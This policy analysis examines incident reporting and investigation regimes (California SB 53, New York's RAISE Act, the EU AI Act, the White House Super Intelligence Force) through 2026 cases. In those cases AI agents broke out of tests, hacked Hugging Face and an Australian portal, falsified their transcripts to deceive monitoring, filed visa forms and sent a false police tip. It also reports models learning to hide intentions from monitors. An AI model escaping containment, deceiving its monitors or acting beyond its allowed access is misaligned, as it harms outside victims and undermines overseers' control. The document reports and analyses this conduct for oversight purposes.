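The clause on systemic vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain offers a better route to a review. Developers worldwide download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so an attacker who could alter them might reach many other systems. The near-miss clause might also apply if investigators could show that the agents had come close to a federal agency or a critical system. However, both clauses would more easily justify a review of how Hugging Face protects its platform than a review of how OpenAI trained and supervised its agents, for which the public has only OpenAI's account.

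The breach at Services Australia, the country's social services agency, would almost certainly fall outside the board's core remit. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government statistics portal, and US definitions of federal systems and critical infrastructure do not cover Australian ones. This is awkward because the evidence about the agents is in the United States, where an American board could subpoena it but an Australian one could not. The board might examine the breach as part of a wider supply-chain study, but Australia would have no right to request one.

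In the third case, an agent under test filed visa forms through the State Department's website, which is plainly a federal information system. This may not count as a hack, because the form is open to the public and the agent may not have bypassed any security. If the board read "hack" to mean breaking in, it would have to decline the case. Federal information security law defines an incident more broadly, to include violations of a system's acceptable use policy, and false applications would probably qualify. Congress could resolve the question by adopting that definition in the bill.

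The new board's authority would be strongest over the least serious incident, which involved unwanted paperwork. It would be doubtful over hundreds of agents breaking into a company, and weakest over a breach of an allied government. The old board's remit was wider. Its charter covered "significant cyber incidents", which Hanson explains depended on the likely harm and not on whether there was a hacker. Biden's order applied to both federal and non-federal systems, and the definition it borrowed from a 2016 directive included harm to foreign relations. In principle, the old board could have reviewed the Hugging Face attack if officials considered the likely harm serious enough, and conceivably the Australian breach too, but it could not have compelled OpenAI to answer questions about either.

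A simple fix would be to define the board's remit by the source of the incident as well as the victim. The board could then investigate whenever an agent belonging to a US developer gained unauthorised access to anyone else's system. Many of these cases would be trivial, so the board would need to be free to decline most of them, as the NTSB does outside aviation. It would also need to learn of the incidents, which can take months. The agents entered the Australian portal in June 2026, and OpenAI found out in August. According to the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, the company told his government on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox.

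## Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

A board can investigate only the incidents it hears about. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report agents that break out. California, New York and the European Union have passed reporting laws, and the Hugging Face break-in was their first serious test. California officials said OpenAI had no duty to report it. OpenAI reported it to the EU, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

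### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes reporting duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

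| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is reportable? | Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
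| Who reports to whom? | Frontier developers, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
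| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| What stays confidential? | The reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Largely follows California | The reports, under the Act's general secrecy rules |
| What does the public see? | An anonymised annual summary | An annual report | Nothing by right |

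The European Union's penalties can be much larger than California's. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* explains that only California's attorney general can seek the $1 million penalty. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the European figure as 3% of turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. A large developer could easily pay California's fine, so the state relies mostly on the developer's concern for its reputation.

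But the California Legislature's *SB 53* weakens that concern by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law. Instead, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, Cal OES sends the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised totals. The State of California's register of agency reports lists the first one as due on 1 January 2027. It will not count the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI security incident of 2026, if officials keep to their view of that incident.

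Large developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. They submit these summaries through the channel described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state might learn from them that a developer's agents are hard to contain, but the summaries are a poor substitute for a report that some agents have escaped.

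### Why the break-in fell below California's threshold

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had predicted this difficulty in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They noted that three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial damage was limited.

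The remaining kind of incident doesn't require harm. It occurs only when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and thereby demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, so it was unclear whether they had deceived anyone. METR's team later found that some agents had falsified their own transcripts, which is one way to subvert monitoring, but it published this finding more than two weeks after Snow gave his answer.

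The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking only inside the test. Arnold and Llerena also think the exception arguably doesn't apply.

They regard catastrophic risk as the hardest condition to meet. They think the break-in was far from causing mass injury or billion-dollar damage, and that although it demonstrated dangerous capabilities, most improvements in AI models do too. But an official who wanted a report could have made a decent case for one, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control, if it could cause damage on that scale. Hundreds of agents had just done both, though they did not cause damage on that scale.

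Still, a reporting duty is badly designed if it depends on first showing that the model was deceptive. As Arnold and Llerena observe, a developer may have to investigate an incident before it can know this, and officials need the report to start asking questions.

Lawmakers chose the high threshold deliberately. Amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The phrase "loss of control of a frontier model" describes what happened in July well, but the definition also requires death or injury.

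New York similarly narrowed its definition of a reportable incident. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* quotes an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which made an incident reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", with examples including models acting autonomously without a user's request. That version might well have covered the break-in. The final version uses essentially California's definition, so if the RAISE Act had been in force in July, OpenAI could have made the same argument for not reporting.

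State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill but now wants SB 53 strengthened. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. It is reasonable to exclude a phishing attack on a payroll department, but less reasonable to exclude an attack by the company's own AI agents.

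A compulsory report would have given California little information, because the state requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The deadline runs from discovery. OpenAI concluded on about 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so it could have waited until 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. New York's deadline would have been 23 July. Neither deadline would have helped Hugging Face while it was cleaning up after an unknown attacker.

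### OpenAI's report to the EU

The AI Act requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined and that industry has complained about this.

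The break-in does not fit that definition well. It killed nobody and caused no irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. "Serious harm to property" is the closest category, since the agents copied private code and Hugging Face had to replace credentials, but that would be a strained reading of the phrase. Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably does not cover the attack.

The European Commission's guidance probably made the difference. It counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. The guidance isn't binding, but OpenAI had signed the code. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable but future incidents may not be.

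Some lawyers raise a different objection, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI was testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing in terms of planned trials, and the attack was not a planned trial. If these lawyers are right, the Act is weakest during internal testing, when developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

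The Commission is nonetheless investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had got into three outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin reports that the Commission's first requests under the Act cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, but the AI Office can request information about them without OpenAI's agreement. Since 2 August it has been able to fine companies that withhold information or give misleading answers.

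The enforcement unit's main weakness is its small size. The Next Web reported in July that it had 36 people to supervise every provider of the most powerful models.

The AI Office also depends on companies to decide which incidents are serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no report on two other incidents. In one, agents turned a German website into a message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security hole. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious" rather narrowly. That reading may be legally defensible, but it means the AI Office learned of the RubyGems incident without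 receiving a formal report.

### What a report about an agent should contain

Even a prompt report is of little use if it leaves out what investigators need. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report should contain when somebody attacks an AI agent. Its premise is that an incident with an ordinary chatbot may involve only one input and one output, while an agent takes many steps, each of which may look harmless by itself.

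A report should therefore describe the whole sequence that led to the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues would include the agent's message history, its command logs and the systems it connected to. They would also include everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, because an attacker may have planted false information there weeks earlier. The report should also state which tools the agent had, how much autonomy it used and could have used, and which agents delegated work to which others.

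The study's list is meant for incidents caused by outside attackers, but the study suggests that the description of the agent could also help when the AI itself causes the incident, as at Hugging Face. The delegation records would have been especially useful there, because one agent was sending out hundreds of assignments. The study collects expert opinion, though, and doesn't test whether longer reports lead to better diagnoses.

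*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts with the possible causes of an incident and identifies the evidence needed to check them. The causes it covers are system factors, such as training data, learning methods and the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information available; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misunderstands something or makes a bad decision.

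The Hugging Face break-in seems to have had all three kinds of cause. The main model's training for persistence and collaboration was a system factor. The impossible targets in the test and the credentials in a public dataset were contextual factors. The agents' mistaken belief that the scoring system would read their transcripts was a cognitive error. Addressing these causes would require changing the training, repairing the test, and telling agents how OpenAI will grade them. A report that mentioned only the stolen credentials would not lead to any of these changes.

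Logs are the obvious evidence for the agents' mistaken assumption, but they contain little information about training. To understand training's role, Ezell and colleagues want documentation of the system and access to it. They give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI itself struggled to find the cause, and concluded that several changes that each looked beneficial may have done harm in combination.

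They also cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating and the model learned to hide its intentions. A report that relies on an agent's written reasoning should therefore state whether training rewarded or penalised that reasoning.

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in the report from what the developer should keep and show to investigators on request. This division is sensible because transcripts can be too long to submit. California's four items cover far less than what Ezell and colleagues would include in the report itself. The EU's code goes further by including the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues criticized a draft of the code for not explaining how to do that analysis or what evidence to use.

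### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, proposes seven changes to the American state laws and the EU's rules. California and the EU already do parts of what it recommends.

| GovAI's recommendation | California now | EU now |
|---|---|---|
| Include near misses | Only dangerous deception of the developer | Not in the Act's definition |
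| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Yes, apart from some evaluations | Disputed |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | No | No, though the AI Office can investigate |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | No | No |
| Specify what data developers must keep | No | The code requires signatories to keep incident records for five years |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | No | No, but a report is not an admission of wrongdoing |
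| Require plans for fixes, check them and share the lessons | No | Reports must cover corrective measures, but there is no routine sharing |

The usual objection to including near misses is that agents often exceed their permissions, and an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one. Arnold and Llerena would reduce this burden by requiring little information about most events. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, perhaps as anonymous totals, and file detailed reports only for serious ones. Officials could also revise the list of reportable incidents, so that companies could stop reporting a type of incident once it was well understood.

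That reply works if the trigger is simple enough. For example, the law could require a report whenever an agent gets into a system outside the test without permission, whether or not it does any harm. The Hugging Face break-in would plainly qualify, and nobody would have to argue about deception first. The reply works less well for misbehaviour that stays inside the company, because a developer with poor monitoring would detect little and so have little to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for the company's own risk assessments, which would help if somebody checks the assessments.

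A reporting law that covers evaluations can exempt behaviour that a test was designed to produce, as long as the behaviour stays inside the test environment. Without this exemption, safety researchers who provoke bad behaviour on purpose would needlessly have to file a report every time they succeeded.

Independent investigations are expensive, even when they are as narrow as METR's inquiry at OpenAI, and very few people can do the work. GovAI would limit the requirement to "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses, which would keep the number of investigations down. A legal requirement would also create steady demand for evaluators' work, giving them a reason to train more people.

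Who chooses the investigators matters more. If the company does, it can pick a friendly firm and set a narrow scope, and the requirement will add little to what happened in August. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would instead require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours and give that agency enough access to investigate. The agency could also order all relevant AI providers to improve their security. This fixes the conflict of interest, but the government would have to hire researchers whom AI companies pay far more. As a reasonable compromise, a public body could choose outside experts and set the questions, and developers could pay through a common levy.

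Attribution means being able to tell whose agent did something, which Hugging Face could not do when it discovered the break-in. Developers could log all traffic leaving their own networks and run a contact point where a victim could ask whether an attack matched it. This would not rely on labels, which an agent trying to avoid detection won't carry and criminals could forge. Outsiders can help as well. California accepts reports from members of the public, which CSET also recommended in 2024, and independent researchers exposed the RubyGems activity.

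Investigators also need operators to have kept records. The AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and operators must keep them for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually. The RubyGems case supports their concern, since about four months passed between the agents' activity in May and the researchers' disclosure in September. The law also doesn't specify which tool calls, memory changes or delegations to record. The EU has postponed most of the high-risk requirements to December 2027 or later.

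Keeping more data means more could be stolen, and the experts warned that attackers might target the reporting infrastructure itself. This is a good reason not to build a single large government archive. Developers could keep the full records themselves, in storage that neither their agents nor their staff can alter, and send officials only the extracts they ask for. A company that loses the records during an investigation should face a penalty. Otherwise, companies will sometimes be better off destroying them.

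GovAI's last recommendation goes beyond reporting. An agency that checks repairs could end up telling developers how to train their models, which few officials are qualified to do. It can avoid this by testing whether the bad behaviour has stopped and leaving the method to the company. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office can already require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model. In most cases a rival needs only the general cause of an incident, which should answer any objection from companies that sharing lessons would give away their training methods. For example, "Agents in training learned to cheat through a shared package server" would usefully warn other developers without revealing trade secrets.

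### California's lawsuit and the case for a safe harbour

In August 2026 California told OpenAI that the company had no duty to report the break-in, then sued the company over it on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

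This isn't contradictory, because one law can require a company to prevent harm and another can require it to report harm, but it puts candid companies in a difficult position. OpenAI had volunteered that its staff let the test continue after an early alert, which would help anyone trying to prove that the attack was foreseeable. Lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed, and some will advise their clients to publish less, keep internal findings under legal privilege and refuse outside researchers.

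Lawsuits are one of the few ways to hold developers responsible. Fischer and Presta point out that the federal hacking law requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. The private suit over the same break-in includes the claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If courts reject that claim, developers will have less reason to secure their tests. Developers who don't disclose an incident also run the risk that a victim such as Hugging Face may go public first.

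Existing reporting laws do little to reassure companies that their reports won't be used against them. California exempts the reports from its public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors, but the attorney general can still use them. In the EU, a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. However, the AI Office can still investigate the reported facts and impose a fine.

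*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy research institute IAPS, proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI suggests testing such safe harbours in a trial first. This protection could let a negligent company escape the consequences by reporting promptly. Pilots who report their mistakes to NASA get some protection from punishment, but they have usually made a single mistake, whereas an AI company may have ignored warnings for weeks.

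The best answer is to protect the report but still allow punishment for the conduct it describes. Congress did this in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Courts cannot admit as evidence the reports that companies must file under the act, but the underlying facts remain available to anyone who can obtain them another way. Under a similar rule, California could still have sued OpenAI, demanded its logs and questioned its staff, but it could not have used the company's report to the regulator as evidence. The protection should lapse if a company files late or knowingly leaves out something important.

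A single state can offer only limited protection to companies that report incidents. California could promise not to use a company's report against it, but that promise would not bind a federal agency or the other states that have opened inquiries. A company deciding how much to disclose therefore has to consider the authority most likely to use the report against it. Only Congress could make a promise that holds in every American court, and even that would not protect the company from a European Union fine.

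## The White House channel for AI incidents

The White House started telling AI companies to report incidents to its own officials while Congress was considering new boards and state reporting laws were catching none of the known break-outs. It set up the main parts of this channel between 29 September and 16 October 2026. During that period, Anthropic disclosed a batch of incidents whose victims included the State Department and a city police force.

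### The visa applications and the police tip

Anthropic asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The State Department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and it told the public on 9 October, more than four months after the first applications.

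In July an Anthropic model also sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the company for taking roughly two months to detect and report the tip.

Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. A legal deadline that starts at discovery, like California's, would have saved the police a week or two at most. Better monitoring would have saved much more, but neither California's deadline nor anything the White House has asked for can make a company notice an incident it has overlooked.

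Anthropic had looked for this sort of behaviour. On 30 July it disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had got into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, and that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. But a review of cybersecurity tests would probably not catch a model filling in the wrong visa form, and the model filed more applications in August.

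### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force at the start of October. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group and leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

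The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). One of its stated aims is to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). That aim is legitimate, but it gives the Force a reason to prefer news that makes regulation look unnecessary.

Hoefer reports that, after Anthropic's disclosure, the Force told developers to report any incident with their models immediately and to repair the damage without delay. Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they did not name a penalty.

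The Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

Michael got the job of designing the reporting process, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which a user gets a model to bypass its safeguards) and other problems. According to Stan, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so Michael apparently has to design a process that companies will use voluntarily. In mid-November he was still working on it with the companies.

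### What the October guidance asks of developers

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers that train and test highly capable agents. According to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the document is the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test environments. NIST had already been working on the subject. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people on 14 May, two months before the Hugging Face attack.

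NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident can qualify even if it harms nobody and affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies exclude cases in which an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page.

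The Hugging Face attack and the visa applications plainly meet this definition. The police tip probably does too, because the agencies list unauthorised communication with outsiders among their examples. California's law covered none of the three. The federal government therefore has a much better definition of an incident than California, but has attached no reporting duty to it.

The definition still lets each developer decide what counts as "significant", because the agencies tell developers to set their own criteria for severity and list severity scores as a subject for future work. The agencies also describe the concept inconsistently. In a press release on 20 October, the NSA refers to actions "with real-world impacts", which a company might take to exclude an agent that seized control of an internal server and went no further.

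Several of the practices would have made the July attack harder, since OpenAI's agents communicated and reached the internet through a shared package server. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to restrict agents' communication with one another to intended channels, use computing infrastructure only once where possible, and allow network access only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They also tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such a channel could have helped Hugging Face when it was trying to identify its attacker.

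Other practices address different failures from the summer. One is for developers to validate and secure their monitoring systems, which OpenAI's agents had deceived by falsifying transcripts. Another is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the company resumed its cyber tests in July. According to Hoefer, the agencies also want tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report.

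The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer reports that developers can send information about incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. If Michael's process has a separate point of contact, a company in an emergency will have to work out which federal office to call first.

### The accord and its auditors

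The White House Accord on Super Intelligence predates the guidance. Company leaders signed it with President Trump on 29 September, the same day as an executive order on AI. The signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, committed to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

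On 3 December, the White House said six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Oddly, companies will hire their auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The early deadline keeps companies from using unfinished standards as an excuse to do nothing. But a company that hires its own auditor can agree on a narrow scope with it, as OpenAI did with METR. The January standards would be a good place to specify what an auditor must be allowed to see and whether it can publish its findings without the company's approval.

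An auditor would also do a different job from an investigator. It could check in advance whether a developer keeps transcripts, secures its monitors and responds to alerts. After an incident, an investigator would still have to find out why the model behaved as it did. An auditor that had recently approved the developer's controls would have a reason to avoid that question.

### Promises without a law behind them

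None of these measures legally binds the companies. The ten practices are voluntary, no statute backs the Force's demand for immediate disclosure, and President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", according to Stan.

The government could still penalize companies for breaking some of the promises. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, and for years it has used this power against firms that broke public promises about privacy. A company that announced an outside audit and never held one might face a similar case. However, Ferguson would decide whether to bring it, and a company in favour with the White House might reasonably expect him not to.

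The federal rule that will make cyber incident reporting mandatory, which Congress ordered in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), is also taking a long time. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) described CISA adding more technical detail to its incident form on 10 November 2026, when the rule was still waiting for White House review. Even when the rule takes effect, it will only require reports from critical infrastructure operators that are attacked, so a developer whose agents carry out an attack will not have to report it unless the developer is also a victim.

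In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration's embrace of legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. The Force tried leniency in November, when officials advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months so that companies would volunteer reports of critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company with a news page, and its article gives inconsistent dates for the meeting, so the details deserve some caution.

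If the account is right, the officials were right about the problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would be as useful to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. But advice to agencies is a weak safe harbour because they can ignore it, and a company that reports in the eleventh month will want to know whether regulators may use the report in the thirteenth. The advice also doesn't cover the states. On 16 November, within days of the meeting, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

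### Speed, secrets and politics

| Question | The White House channel |
|---|---|
| Who runs it? | The Super Intelligence Force; Michael is designing the reporting process |
| Who pays? | Presumably the members' own departments |
| What triggers it? | Incidents involving a developer's models; the guidance adds near misses |
| What can it compel? | Nothing, though some members' agencies have powers of their own |
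| Who sees the evidence? | Officials, to the extent that companies share it |
| What is published? | Whatever the companies or the White House choose |
| Who checks it? | The president, and Congress if it holds hearings |
| What follows? | Warnings, action by a member's agency, or nothing |

The channel's main advantage is speed. The Force adopted its charter less than two weeks after its leaders were named, while the bills for an independent board will probably lapse in January. Officials can also act on a report before anyone has established the cause, whereas an investigative board can only make recommendations.

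Another strength is access to classified information. In July Hugging Face was dealing with an unknown attacker and had gone to the FBI, while OpenAI had already lost a server to its own agents. If OpenAI had reported the loss when it happened, an official who saw both reports might have connected them before 20 July. Clayton's intelligence agencies could also have checked whether the attack resembled a foreign government's work, which neither METR nor a state emergency office can do.

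The government has some relevant technical skill too. According to Emergent, the NSA and a Commerce Department centre test AI models before release under a voluntary arrangement dating from June 2026. Their staff may already know the model involved in an incident. Having tested it would also give them a reason to play down anything they had missed, as METR's own position shows.

The Force itself can't compel anything, but Ferguson's FTC can demand documents and Bessent's Treasury can sanction foreign hackers. These powers make the Force more effective once it has a report, but they probably also make companies less likely to report. The FTC was already one of the bodies looking into OpenAI's July attack, so a company that reports to the Force is confiding in the head of an agency that may be investigating it. Aviation avoided this problem by having pilots report to NASA instead of the FAA.

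The channel's most basic weakness is that it relies on voluntary promises. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab, and did so only because The Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. Google may have had decent reasons for waiting. But under the White House's arrangement, a company that judges an incident unimportant can keep quiet, and officials will have no record they can use to check that judgment.

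Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the channel works. The Force does not have to publish the reports it receives, count them, or explain what it did about them. Federal records law lets agencies withhold classified material and confidential business information, so journalists may not be able to get the reports. California's yearly summary has little detail, but it does tell the public how many reports were made.

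Every official who leads the Force serves a president with strong views on AI policy and a personal stake in the accord's success. A report of a serious incident at a company that signed the accord would embarrass the White House as well as the company. Officials could withhold it until after an election, or publicise an incident at a company that had fallen out of favour. There is no evidence that anyone has done either, but the Force has none of the features that make such behaviour difficult at the NTSB, such as members from both parties, a public docket or legally required open meetings.

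The government is also an important customer of the companies it would oversee. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following month it put the office responsible for those contracts under Michael, who is now designing the reporting process. An official who has told the armed forces to rely on a model has a reason to hope it is safe.

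Many defence contracts already require companies to report cyber incidents on their networks within 72 hours. Michael could add a similar clause about control incidents to the Pentagon's AI contracts, making reporting compulsory for its suppliers without waiting for Congress. A company that hid an incident would then lose business, but only if the Pentagon were willing to cut off a supplier it needs.

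### Apollo Research's case for reporting to the government

Apollo Research's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) made the best case for a government channel, before any of these incidents. It divides the work into preparation, rapid response and later hardening of defences.

In the first phase, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, which is a structured argument, made up of specific claims, that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. For example, if a developer had claimed that its safeguards stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, a user getting past those safeguards would be a reportable incident even if the user never made anything.

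Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) uses a bioweapon example to explain the other two phases. The developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could bring together specialists in AI security, biological weapons and pandemics to contain the threat. It could then demand documents and partial access to the model's inner workings to find out how the user bypassed the safeguards. Finally, it could require AI developers to improve the filters that detect such attempts.

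There is a good argument for telling the government first and the public later, if at all. A detailed public report would show others how to get past the safeguards, and most of those who could stop an attack work for the government. Apollo Research also shows that each part of its proposal has a precedent in how the United States handles incidents in nuclear power, aviation or dangerous biological research.

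But the proposal would have handled the 2026 incidents unevenly. It requires a national security case only before public release, so it would not have required one for the internal research model that ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A developer could also limit its exposure by making few or vague claims, unless somebody reviewed the case. The false tip in Philadelphia would hardly count as a threat to national security, although it revealed a serious gap in Anthropic's monitoring.

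More importantly, Apollo Research wants an agency with legal authority to obtain information and order changes. The Force has copied the private channel to government but lacks the powers that would make it effective. Secrecy is harder to justify when officials can't check what a company has told them, because outsiders may be the only people able to notice that it left something out.

### The civil-society objection

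Advocacy groups and researchers had been asking for federal incident reporting well before the Force existed, and many wanted something more open or more compulsory. In December 2025 the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, called for a national database of AI incidents. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and the Federation of American Scientists had also supported the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation focused more on compulsion, proposing in October 2026 that companies be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

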